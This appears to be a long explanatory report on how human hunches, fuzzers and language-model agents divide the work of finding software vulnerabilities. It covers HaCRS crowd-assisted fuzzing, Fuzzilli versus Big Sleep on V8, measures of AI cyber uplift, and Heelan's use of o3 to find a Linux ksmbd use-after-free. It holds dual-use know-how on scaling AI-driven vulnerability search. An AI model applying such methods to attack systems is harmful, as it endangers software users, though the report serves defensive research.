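# How much AI assistance amplifies expert intuition in the search for software vulnerabilities

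## Expert hunches and automated search in vulnerability discovery

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its own security rules, for example by giving a stranger another person's files. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official US definitions under *vulnerability*, several of which describe a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. Many programming errors do not fit that description because they annoy users without helping an attacker. Security professionals call a vulnerability a zero-day when the software's maker does not yet know about it, and an attacker who finds it first has a head start.

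People find vulnerabilities partly by hunch. An experienced searcher judges, before there is any proof, that a particular program, component or kind of mistake is worth investigating. Since the 1990s, programs have automated part of the search by generating huge numbers of test inputs, and language models now read code, propose flaws and test them. Many discoveries combine hunches with automation, which raises the questions of who or what found the flaw, and what that implies about the attacks that AI systems could carry out alone or that skilled attackers could carry out with their help.

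### Rare successes against an opponent

Most of the code a searcher examines has no flaw an attacker could use. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported using Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the team pointed out that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

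Discoveries also become rarer over time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 paper of mathematical models, treats the rate of discovery in a piece of software as a power law. The rate drops as the easy flaws are found, but with a long tail, so some flaws surface only after a very long time. One parameter, C, is roughly the initial rate. The other, α, measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. A small α describes a creative tester who keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone, and in the model such a tester eventually finds more flaws than a faster but less creative one. The model doesn't establish that C represents machine volume or that α represents expert insight, and a language model might well improve both parameters.

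More automated search alone may bring steeply diminishing returns. Böhme and colleagues proposed an empirical law for automated testing, restated in *UltraFuzz* (2020), that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. So if doubling the machines finds five more bugs, finding another five requires doubling them again. *UltraFuzz* disputes the law, citing experiments in which adding well-coordinated machines produced more than proportional gains.

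Defenders patch the bugs that others find, and Carlini and colleagues expect almost no trivial ones to remain in heavily audited code. For *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), Happe and Cito interviewed twelve professional security testers. Several complained that web attacks common ten years earlier now seldom turn up, because programmers build on frameworks with safe default settings, and some were thinking of changing specialism. Happe and Cito call this a Red Queen's Race, in which each side must keep improving just to hold its position. Raw counts of flaws from different years are therefore poor measures of skill, because someone searching in 2026 has only the flaws that earlier searchers left behind, plus those in code written since.

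### Five kinds of work

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). Many modern fuzzers also track coverage, the share of the program's code that the inputs have executed. The same paper describes a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically, fast at first and then more and more slowly.

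Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, its documentation or the people who wrote it. Developers of malicious or proprietary programs often scramble the code, or make the program detect when someone is inspecting it, to make this harder. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about code snippets of fewer than 150 lines.

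In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players solve security puzzles to get secret strings that prove they succeeded. The testers Happe and Cito interviewed thought CTFs were an efficient way to learn about one narrow kind of flaw, though specialists in industrial equipment found them shallow.

In a penetration test, a client hires one or two people, typically for five to ten days, to attack a particular system as thoroughly as they can. The testers do most of the work by hand. Clients often provide login details or design documents at the start, which saves the testers time.

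Bug bounties are standing offers of payment to outsiders who report valid flaws under published rules. The hunters generally choose their own targets and are not paid for searches that fail.

Players in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests know that each puzzle has a solution, whereas a penetration tester or bounty hunter may be searching where there is nothing to find. This difference matters for every comparison between people and machines.

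### Where the hunch comes in

Votipka and colleagues watched sixteen experienced reverse engineers recreate a recent job on a shared screen and asked about each decision as it came up. These observations and the interviews by Happe and Cito show fairly concretely what expert judgement consists of.

Much of experts' intuition goes into choosing where to look. The reverse engineers began with a quick overview of the program and then read closely only the parts that looked promising. Fourteen of the sixteen relied on past experience to decide where to start; one kept a prioritised list of iPhone app features that tend to go wrong. When nothing in their experience fitted, all sixteen could fall back on cruder rules, such as looking first at the largest functions (self-contained blocks of code). The penetration testers had similar biases. Several became more interested when they saw a file-upload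 feature or PHP, a programming language they held in low regard.

The expert then usually guesses at the kind of flaw. In fifteen of the sixteen sessions, the expert did this by noticing a resemblance to something they had seen before. Votipka and colleagues connect this with recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that Klein and colleagues developed from studies of firefighters, military officers and others who judge a situation quickly by recognising its type. One of the testers in the other study used to write software in C and C++, and now looks for the mistakes he used to make.

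Testers have to interpret odd results. A request that the system should refuse may return data, and the tester cannot tell whether the data belong to the current user or to someone else. An error could mean a vulnerability, a working filter or a harmless fault. The tester's interpretation determines what they try next. One interviewee, apologising for sounding esoteric, spoke of "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy".

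Analysts also have to decide when to stop. Votipka and colleagues never saw a participant read more than 50 lines of code line by line. One participant was working through a puzzling function when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, realised that it was handling a deck of cards, and moved on at once. Another skipped any function that the rest of the program called a hundred times, assuming it was routine error-checking. Testers of industrial systems often abandon reverse engineering because the days the client paid for run out.

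Neither study checked these hunches against the flaws that were actually there, so neither shows how accurate they are. Happe and Cito raise the possibility of survivorship bias, since testers find flaws where they look and may be missing many others where they never look. Some of the rules are also simple enough for a machine to apply. In the OpenBSD search and others like it, Carlini and colleagues had the model, rather than a human expert, judge where to look first. The model rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the search started with the highest-rated files.

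### Organise, innovate, select

*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes a joint search using three roles borrowed from research on human-based computation. The organiser tracks progress towards the goal and decides what to work on, the innovator carries out the tasks and produces candidates, and the selector judges which results are valid. The paper's example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists set the calculations, rooms of human "computers" did them, and the scientists decided which results to keep.

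A three-letter code records who fills the roles, in that order, with H for a human and C for a computer. HCH is the ordinary use of a tool, in which a person sets a job, the machine runs it, and the person reviews the output. CHC describes a crowdwork platform where software assigns small tasks to people and collates their answers. CCC is full automation, which the US defence research agency DARPA required in its Cyber Grand Challenge, where machines competed to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. Some of those machines later played against human teams in the CTF at the hacker conference DEF CON, and had trouble with programs whose logic they could not work out.

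That experience led Shoshitaishvili and colleagues to design a "human-assisted cyber reasoning system" (HaCRS). Its code is C(C|H)C, meaning that the computer organises and selects, and people join in only at the innovation stage, when the automated methods stall. Even helpers without security training raised the number of bugs found from 36 to 56.

Their example of a successful HCH search is the one for flaws in Stagefright, the library that handles video and audio on Android phones. They describe an analyst who gives a fuzzer some starting inputs, collects and fixes the flaws it finds, and then runs it again. The fixes matter because a shallow flaw can keep crashing the program before the fuzzer reaches deeper ones.

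The analyst was Joshua Drake, a security researcher, and by his own account the search took more human work than the three letters suggest. Drake (2015), in *Stagefright*, called a thorough review of Android's code base "arguably impossible", so he had to bet on one part of it. His slides say he chose the Stagefright library because attackers could reach it by many routes, programs that decode complicated file formats often have flaws, users had been complaining publicly about crashes, and other researchers had already published work on fuzzing it. He then narrowed the search to one video format, MPEG-4, partly because it had the most lines of code.

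Drake's first fuzzer, a simple one, ran on real phones for about a week. It produced some 6,200 crashes from around 20 distinct bugs, none of them very interesting. But Drake was also reading code, both while the fuzzer ran and after each crash, and he found about five serious memory errors near the crash sites. He then switched to a fuzzer that steers towards code it has not yet reached. It found five more critical flaws over three weeks, using more than six months of processor time. Drake sorted the results and fixed bugs as they came in, and by the end the code "fuzzed clean".

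HCH fits those three weeks well but fits the first week badly, because in that week the person found the best flaws himself and used the fuzzer mostly to decide where to read. H(C|H)H would fit the first week better.

The same difficulty comes up with newer systems. Carlini and colleagues state that the model found almost all of its flaws with no human intervention after an initial prompt. Within a single project their procedure does look like CCC: the model ranks the files, many copies of it search in parallel, and a further copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and interesting. Zoom out and people reappear at both ends. Staff at Anthropic chose the projects. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because software tools can confirm such errors mechanically and partly because the team knew them well, which is a hunch about the kind of flaw worth hunting. Professional reviewers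 then checked the most severe findings before anyone told the maintainers. (In 198 reports the reviewers gave exactly the model's severity rating 89% of the time, so the last H may not have been changing much.)

The letters also don't record how much each contributor did. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 papers on fuzzing with human involvement and separated monitoring, where people watch and interpret the process, from steering, where they change its course while it runs. An H in the organising role can stand for a single sentence of instruction or for weeks of steering, so working out who found a flaw also requires knowing how much the person did.

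### Uplift and autonomous capability

Uplift is the result people get with AI minus the result they get without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the term with dangerous abilities in mind, while others mean any measurable gain in human performance. Some papers, including *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), instead define uplift as the ratio of the two results, so a rise in success rate from 2% to 10% counts as fivefold uplift rather than eight percentage points. The choice of definition makes a large difference when people almost always fail without AI.

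One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a critical threshold at the point where AI gives a moderately skilled person enough "material uplift" to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The proposed test compares a group that has access to the model with one that doesn't.

Autonomous capability is what an AI system achieves without substantive human help once someone has set it a goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks it by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of every 8 months in November 2025. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

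A forecaster who tracks only one of these quantities can be badly wrong. Suppose experts with an AI system find far more flaws than experts without it. The experts' hunches may be essential, in which case skilled people remain the bottleneck and the danger grows mainly among those who already have the skill. Or the system may be doing nearly everything, and would have found the same flaws with a beginner or with no one guiding it. The uplift is the same in both cases, and only running the AI alone can distinguish them. Drake's search included no such run, so it shows how the work was divided but doesn't measure how much his judgement contributed.

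Low measured uplift can also understate what a system can do, since people may use it badly or give up on it early. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found mostly statistically insignificant uplift from 2025 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 had made cyberattacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The later models were also more capable, so comparing the two findings does not isolate the effect of taking people out of the loop.

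Autonomous scores, by contrast, leave out what an expert could add by picking a better target or noticing a more serious flaw near an unremarkable crash, so they may understate what the most skilled attackers can do with the same model. But they are directly relevant to scale. A search that needs an expert's attention throughout can grow only as fast as the supply of experts, while the thousand runs against OpenBSD needed little more than money.

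## Fuzzing guided by people, and fuzzing compared with AI agents

Researchers have been adding people to fuzzers for almost twenty years. Two experiments, from 2017 and 2022, compared fuzzing with human help to fuzzing without it. Language models now do much of what the people did. In October 2026, Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, compared a fuzzer with a language-model agent searching the same program.

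### How a fuzzer gets stuck

Yu and colleagues divide fuzzing into five stages. Someone first prepares the program, usually by adding code that records which parts of it run, and writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the program. They then gather seeds, the example inputs the fuzzer starts from. After that, the fuzzer normally works without human help. It picks a seed, alters it to make new inputs, runs the program on them and logs any crash or hang. It adds inputs that reach new code to the pool of seeds and repeats the process.

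Small changes keep reaching new code this way until the program makes a check that no small change can pass. *Homo in Machina* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from `file`, a utility that identifies file types. Part of its code handles a complex Microsoft document format in which each document is like a small file system. A fuzzer without such a document as a seed would have to assemble a valid one by chance. Studies cited in the paper found that coverage usually levels off within 24 hours.

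Sometimes the harness limits what code a fuzzer can reach. The harness for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, always called the library with no options set, so no amount of fuzzing could reach code that runs only when an option is set.

A person can often clear these obstacles quickly, by finding a sample document online to use as a seed or making a small edit to the harness to switch on the missing options. When large parts of a program remain unexplored, a person can also decide which ones are worth exploring. They can do all of this without a theory about where the bug is.

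Symbolic execution is an automated alternative that treats a program's checks as equations and solves for an input that passes them. Mechanical Phish, a machine that competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, used it whenever its fuzzer stalled. But the equations can become too hard to solve, and the method makes only small changes to inputs the fuzzer already has. In a game, it may find an input that reaches the next branch of the code, but it doesn't use the goal of the game to guide its search.

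### Three hundred untrained helpers

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built their human-assisted system, HaCRS, on top of Mechanical Phish. They tested it on 85 small programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, each with at least one known vulnerability. The baseline, Mechanical Phish's usual combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution, crashed 36 of the programs.

The helpers were just over 300 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, plus five computer science students. A worker saw a short description of a program, logs of earlier sessions and a list of messages that the program could print but hadn't printed yet. The worker then tried to type something that made the program do something new. The system passed these inputs to the fuzzer as seeds. The team spent about $2,000 on workers across all its experiments.

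| Configuration | Median coverage | Programs crashed, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers alone | 47.2% | 0 |
| Workers and students, no fuzzer | 47.2% | 1 |
| Fuzzer alone | 42.9% | 28 |
| Fuzzer with symbolic execution (baseline) | 44.9% | 36 |
| Fuzzer with human help | 52.4% | 48 |
| Fuzzer with both | 53.5% | 56 |

Help from people raised the number of programs crashed by 20, or 55%, over the baseline, though people working alone crashed almost none. They were good at reaching code inside a program, which the fuzzer could then crash.

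The workers mostly contributed everyday knowledge. One program took pizza orders and required customers to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The workers' inputs covered 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automated methods. For a small database, the figures were 55.5% and 12.1%, because people worked out how to store and retrieve records while the automated system mostly produced invalid commands.

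On six programs that required technical knowledge and offered few clues with everyday meaning, the fuzzer with human help reached a median coverage of 17%, no better than the fuzzer alone. Adding symbolic execution raised the median to 42%.

The choice of programs favoured the helpers. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues started from 250 and kept the 85 whose input a person could reasonably read and type. The experiment also reveals little about expertise, because five students who contributed 115 inputs could hardly move the averages. (They did find one bug without any fuzzing, in a program that stored variables and did arithmetic.)

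The gain of 20 programs probably doesn't carry over to the present, because language models have plenty of the common-sense knowledge about pizzas and databases that the 2017 machine lacked.

### A ranked list for the analyst

Bundt and colleagues observed that people are better than fuzzers at reaching new code but have far less time, so they wrote an analysis that shows people where to spend it. After some hours of fuzzing, the analysis looks for points in the program that the fuzzer reached but never got past, and ranks them by how much code lies behind each one. Where it can, it also records whether the input or the harness controls the check that blocks the fuzzer.

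The baseline was AFL++, a leading general-purpose fuzzer, running for 24 hours with its standard seeds and harness. In the other condition, the fuzzer ran for 12 hours, stopped while an analyst worked on the top 20 regions, and then ran for another 12 hours with whatever the analyst had added. The team repeated each condition 50 times on each of seven open-source projects. The analyst's work took about eight hours per program.

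Coverage rose by 94% on proj4, which converts between map projections, by 39% on libxml2, and by 10% to 31% on four others. It did not rise on libjpeg-turbo, which decodes images. Bundt and colleagues report a median gain of 13%, although the median of the seven figures they list is 14%.

On five of the seven projects, fuzzing for 24 hours with the analyst's additions achieved more than fuzzing for 96 hours without them.

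The largest gain took little insight. Most of the code the fuzzer had missed in proj4 handled specific projections, of which the library supports 154. The fuzzer never produced their names in four days. The analyst took them from the function names and typed them in.

The analyst spent about 16 hours on libjpeg-turbo, twice the usual time, and made no progress. The blocked code concerned the mathematics of image compression, in which the analyst was no expert. General programming knowledge worked well overall across the seven projects, but this was the only one that seemed to need specialist knowledge. An expert might have done better, but the team didn't try one.

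Human changes can also reduce coverage. When the analyst altered the harness for lcms, a colour-management library, median coverage fell by 18% because the new settings closed off code that the old ones had reached. Running both versions and pooling the results raised coverage by 24%.

The experiment compares a person who has the list with no person. Measuring how much the ranking contributes would require also testing analysts without the list. Bundt and colleagues argue that the ranking saves a lot of reading. In freetype2, a font library, an analyst who instead reviewed the ten functions with the most unreached code might have to read 1,896 lines.

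### Why coverage is not a count of bugs

Bundt and colleagues measured code coverage and didn't count bugs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, but running the code isn't always enough, because many bugs appear only when the program is in a particular state. The fuzzer may run the faulty line thousands of times without producing that state.

The HaCRS results show that covering more code can fail to turn up more bugs. Untrained workers covered more code than the fuzzer but crashed no programs, while the fuzzer crashed 28. In one of the 85 programs, which stored song lyrics and rejected certain words, people and the automated system reached about the same coverage. But the people had noticed a gloomy message on the opening screen and guessed what kind of words the program checked for. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran a fuzzer for an hour from each set of inputs, and only the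 human set led to the bug.

Google (2024) reported a similar result with harnesses written by a language model. A human-written harness already tested one function in cJSON, a JSON library, but fuzzing with a new model-written harness exposed a vulnerability in that function. Another flaw that Google found this way had probably existed for two decades.

Ganguly and Menzies (2025) point out in *From Coverage to Causes* that fuzzers guided by coverage often ignore inputs that trigger vulnerabilities, because those inputs reach no new code. They propose learning from past bugs which features mark an input as risky. Experts have long written rules for this by hand, but Ganguly and Menzies describe the existing ones as brittle and hard to adapt.

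So a 94% rise in coverage on proj4 might have led to many new bugs or to none.

### The jobs that language models have taken over

Yu and colleagues reviewed 35 technical papers and nine surveys, distinguishing between monitoring and steering. Of the 25 systems in their main comparison, 23 let people watch the program's execution, typically through dashboards and coverage maps, but none lets them change how execution proceeds. Most steering happens earlier, when people choose seeds or prepare the program. An expert who spots a problem halfway through a run usually has to stop the fuzzer, change something and start again.

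The number of such papers has fallen as language models have improved. The models now write seeds and harnesses, as well as generators for complicated formats such as images and PDFs when an ordinary fuzzer stops making progress. One system extracts the rules for valid messages from a network protocol's published specification and composes new messages when coverage levels off. Others find inputs that pass a particular check, or sort crashes afterwards. These tasks include nearly everything the helpers did in the 2017 and 2022 experiments.

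Yu and colleagues still want people to set the strategy and check the results. They warn that models produce invalid harnesses and false positives, and they argue that current models can't easily replace expert knowledge. They support the warning better than the claim about expertise, because their review includes no test comparing an expert with a model in the same role.

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system being built at Poland's national cybersecurity centre, in which a language model analyses the code, generates the tests and classifies the results. The system is meant to remove the many hours of preparation that fuzzing needs before each run.

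*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system that Team Atlanta built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a more recent contest for autonomous machines, which the team won. The team found that giving a Java fuzzer more computing power wasn't enough, because the hard vulnerabilities needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes couldn't produce. Team Atlanta used language-model agents to supply such inputs, as people had done in HaCRS.

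*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes another combination of agents and coverage-guided fuzzing, which detected 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark. The agents mark suspicious points in the code to limit the search, and the fuzzer provides concrete results to check those points against. The system also found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 real projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them.

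### Fuzzilli against Big Sleep

In the systems just described, models help fuzzers. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared the two working separately on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google tests V8 heavily, and its bugs tend to be complicated.

The fuzzer was Fuzzilli, which Groß wrote for JavaScript engines like V8. He compared it with Big Sleep, a newer AI agent that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind. In 2024, the Big Sleep team announced the agent's first real discovery, a memory error in the database program SQLite. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reported that Google's researchers had failed to find the same flaw by fuzzing. But according to ITPro, the team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would be at least as effective. Running Fuzzilli on V8 is a good test of that opinion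 because Fuzzilli was built for JavaScript engines.

Both tools look for bugs in newly added code as part of Google's routine testing. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test that demonstrates any bug it finds. Groß counted the reports each tool filed from April to September 2026.

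| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads on total reports partly because, in its early months, it filed many about configuration and how parts of V8 fitted together. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These problems were real but had little effect on security.

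Most of the reports are not labelled as vulnerabilities. Among those that are, Fuzzilli is well ahead, but this count includes duplicates. ClusterFuzz, Google's crash-sorting system, recognises a repeated bug by the sequence of functions running when the program crashed, so it may file one flaw twice if the flaw causes crashes in two slightly different ways. Groß describes a report that ClusterFuzz opened on 11 May and closed the same day, without any developer working on it. A fix for another report had most likely removed the underlying flaw.

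Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. About a fifth of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities met this standard, and almost half of Big Sleep's did. As a share of all reports, though, the two tools' actionable vulnerabilities were nearly equal, at 12% for Fuzzilli and 10% for Big Sleep.

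The last count is the most useful for comparing the tools, and Groß reads it as roughly a tie. If two equally good tools divided 82 discoveries between them at random, a gap of eight or more would occur over 40% of the time. Under the rule, credit for a shared discovery also goes to whichever report the developers keep, which probably favours Fuzzilli a little because it usually tests new code first.

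Groß doesn't estimate the cost per bug, since Google hasn't tuned either system to minimise it. He also leaves other targets to later work. V8 is about as favourable a target as a fuzzer could have, because its fuzzer was built for it and refined over years, so a tie there may well mean that agents are ahead on ordinary software. That is a guess, but it fits the wider trend at Google. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini models to automate finding, sorting and fixing vulnerabilities.

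### How far the two searches overlap

In the records from those six months, Groß found a 25% overlap between the bugs the two tools reported. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

The lower figure reflects only the flaws that both tools reported, which are fewer than those both could have found. Once one tool has reported a flaw and a developer has fixed it, the other tool can no longer find it. Reports of the same flaw can also look so different that nobody connects them. Groß acknowledges that the method tends to underestimate overlap, so he ran the experiments to test which vulnerabilities both approaches could find in principle.

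The higher figure may also be biased. A recent language model's training data may include some of the older vulnerabilities and their fixes, which would make Big Sleep look better at rediscovering them.

On either figure, many vulnerabilities were found by only one of the approaches, and Groß recommends that software makers use both. Chance alone could produce these figures, even if fuzzers and models find the same kinds of flaw. Suppose two tools have identical abilities, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. A share *p*² of the flaws is found by both, and 2*p* − *p*² by at least one. The overlap, as a share of everything found, is then *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 40% and 60% when *p* is 75%.

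Real flaws vary in difficulty, and both tools will tend to find the easy ones, which raises the overlap. A low overlap is therefore some evidence that the tools really do find different flaws. Running each tool twice and measuring the overlap between its own two runs would give better evidence. In the thousand runs that Anthropic's team made against OpenBSD, nobody could tell in advance which run would find the worst flaw, which suggests that two runs of the same language model could overlap surprisingly little.

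A comparison between models points the same way. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which Echo, a security vendor, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects using the same procedure. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats and false positives. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. Evidently, models that work in broadly similar ways can overlap less in what they find than Fuzzilli and Big Sleep do. Some of the 121 may still be false positives, though, and these could make the overlap look smaller, since there is no reason to expect different models to make the same mistakes.

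There are also more direct reasons to think the tools have different strengths. A fuzzer needs a visible sign of failure, usually a crash. Logic bugs, where the software breaks one of its own unwritten rules, rarely produce such a sign, and Big Sleep's report about the unsafe settings is close to this type. Flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations also remain hard to fuzz, according to a conference talk by Groß and Smith. The fuzzer's advantage is that it doesn't have to understand the code, so it can find a failure that no person or AI reading the code would have thought to look for.

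### The expertise inside the tools

Neither tool had an expert at its side during those six months, but both depended on earlier human judgement.

Fuzzilli contains a great deal of expert intuition. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) aimed the fuzzer at the compiler in JavaScript engines that turns frequently used code into fast machine instructions while a page is running, on a hunch that serious flaws would be there. The fuzzer alters programs in an intermediate language that Groß designed for the purpose, rather than altering JavaScript text directly (Fratric, 2021). Random changes to ordinary program text mostly produce nonsense that the engine rejects at once, and a well-designed intermediate language avoids much of that waste. Every run since has benefited from this one-time work by an expert.

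Big Sleep began with a more obvious human hint. Project Zero (2024) gave the model details of a bug that developers had already fixed and asked it to look for a similar one. The team said that open-ended research was too ambiguous for the models of the time, and that a past bug gave them "a concrete, well-founded theory" to start from. By 2026 the routine version started from each day's changes to the code. This hint is much less specific, but it still reflects a judgement that new code is a good place to look.

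Past bugs remain useful as hints. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes AFuzz, an agent that works from reference bugs and found new bugs in a V8 environment that Big Sleep had already searched. The hints may explain this result, but almost any second search might have found something too.

It is less clear whether agents will keep needing this sort of guidance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. For logic bugs, at least, elaborate procedures designed by people did not improve on letting the model work on its own.

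## A Linux kernel flaw and the NIST curve seeds, two searches shaped by human hunches

People rarely write down what they suspect before a search succeeds, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether their hunches helped. Two public cases are exceptions. In the first, a researcher directed a language model to a program and a kind of flaw he already knew well, and the model reported a flaw he had missed. In the second, people searched for years based on a false recollection. When someone gave a model the question without mentioning that recollection, it found the answer in under half an hour.

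### A flaw Heelan had already found

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, described the first case in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, published in May 2025. He had been auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so a serious flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Reading the code by hand, he found a use-after-free, an error in which a program releases memory and then keeps using it, even though that memory may now hold something else.

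When OpenAI released its o3 model, Heelan tested it on this flaw. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice that one step of logging in can discard the user's record without replacing it, and that other code may still rely on that record. Heelan thought this was hard enough to be interesting, though he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the least a person would have to read to see the whole problem, and asked it the same question 100 times. The model had no tools and couldn't run anything. He then repeated the test with about 12,000 lines, which covered all of ksmbd's commands instead of only the one for starting a session.

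| Model | Lines of code shown | Runs that found the known flaw, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 |

In the narrow test, o3 concluded in another 66 runs that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. (The published figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) There were therefore three or four false positives for each correct report.

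With counts this small, o3's lead of 8 to 3 over Claude Sonnet 3.7 could easily be luck, though Heelan calls o3 two to three times better on this test. The drop from 8 to 1 is harder to attribute to luck, because a gap that large would appear by chance less than 4% of the time if the amount of code made no difference.

### What narrowing the code gained and lost

Models of the time performed worse the more text they were given, which is one reason Heelan didn't give o3 the whole program. The narrow version was about 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the wide version was about 100,000. For each success, o3 read roughly 340,000 tokens in the narrow runs and 10 million in the wide ones, although the second figure is based on a single success.

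That thirtyfold saving depends on knowing which command to look at. A searcher who didn't know would have to examine the commands one by one, and if there were thirty of similar size, the saving would disappear.

The wide runs also produced the more valuable result, a report of a flaw in the logoff command that Heelan hadn't known about. It was another use-after-free involving the same user record. Two connections can share a session, and if one logs off while the other is still working, the second may keep using a record that no longer exists. Groß and Smith class such timing-dependent flaws as hard to fuzz, and Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding one.

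Narrowing the code raised the chance of finding the flaw Heelan already knew about, but it ruled out finding the new one, because the narrow version didn't include the logoff command.

### How much of the discovery was Heelan's

Heelan chose ksmbd, which matters because attackers can reach it over a network. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and gave it a short description of how ksmbd works and the kinds of attacker it must withstand. He also pressed it to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He hadn't tested whether any of these instructions helped, and compared writing them to saying a prayer.

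He then read the reports and put the signal-to-noise ratio in the wide runs at about 1 to 50, which would fit two correct reports from a hundred runs. He could pick out the good report more easily than most people could have, because he had spent time with this code and had already found a flaw involving the same record.

However, Heelan chose the code by a rule rather than by instinct, because he wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated system. Such a system could apply the rule to every command in turn. The rule takes one command and adds every function it calls, then the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. It also adds the code that receives requests and passes them to the right command.

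The rule relied partly on hindsight, because Heelan set the depth at three to include everything needed to understand the known flaw. A system searching for an unknown flaw would have to guess the depth. Too low a depth would leave out necessary code, and too high a depth would lead to the same problem as in the 12,000-line runs.

A machine could have taken over some of Heelan's other choices too. It could have worked through a standard list of flaw types, where use-after-free would come early for a program written in C. Reading the reports would have been the hardest job to hand over in 2025. One commenter on Heelan's post argued that Heelan had made the discovery himself while reviewing output that was mostly wrong. Heelan replied that a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if something can check its answers, and that he found it more helpful to think of the model as a kind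 of fuzzer, drawing samples from a distribution. Software can detect the crashes a fuzzer causes, but checking the model's reports took an expert with time to spare.

Heelan never ran o3 without the hint about use-after-free, or on a program he hadn't studied, so his results can't show how much the hint or his choice of program contributed.

### A mistake in the expert's own repair

o3 also helped Heelan. To fix the original flaw he found, he had proposed erasing the program's reference to the user's record immediately after discarding the record. The logoff command already did this, but o3's report explained that the command was still unsafe because another connection could use the record in the brief moment between the two steps.

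Heelan knew about this property of shared sessions, since he had used it to reach an earlier flaw in ksmbd, but it hadn't occurred to him this time. When he reread o3's reports on the original flaw, he found that some repeated his mistake and others avoided it. He wrote that in theory he would have done a better job with o3 than without it, but that with so many false positives, he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice.

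This sort of uplift doesn't appear in a count of flaws found. It may be worth more to a defender than to an attacker, since a flaw that remains after an attempted fix leaves people exposed when they think they are safe.

### From 2025 to 2026

Heelan concluded that models could make expert researchers much more productive, at least on problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but were not about to replace them. That was a fair conclusion about a model that succeeded 8 times in 100, but those scores are now out of date.

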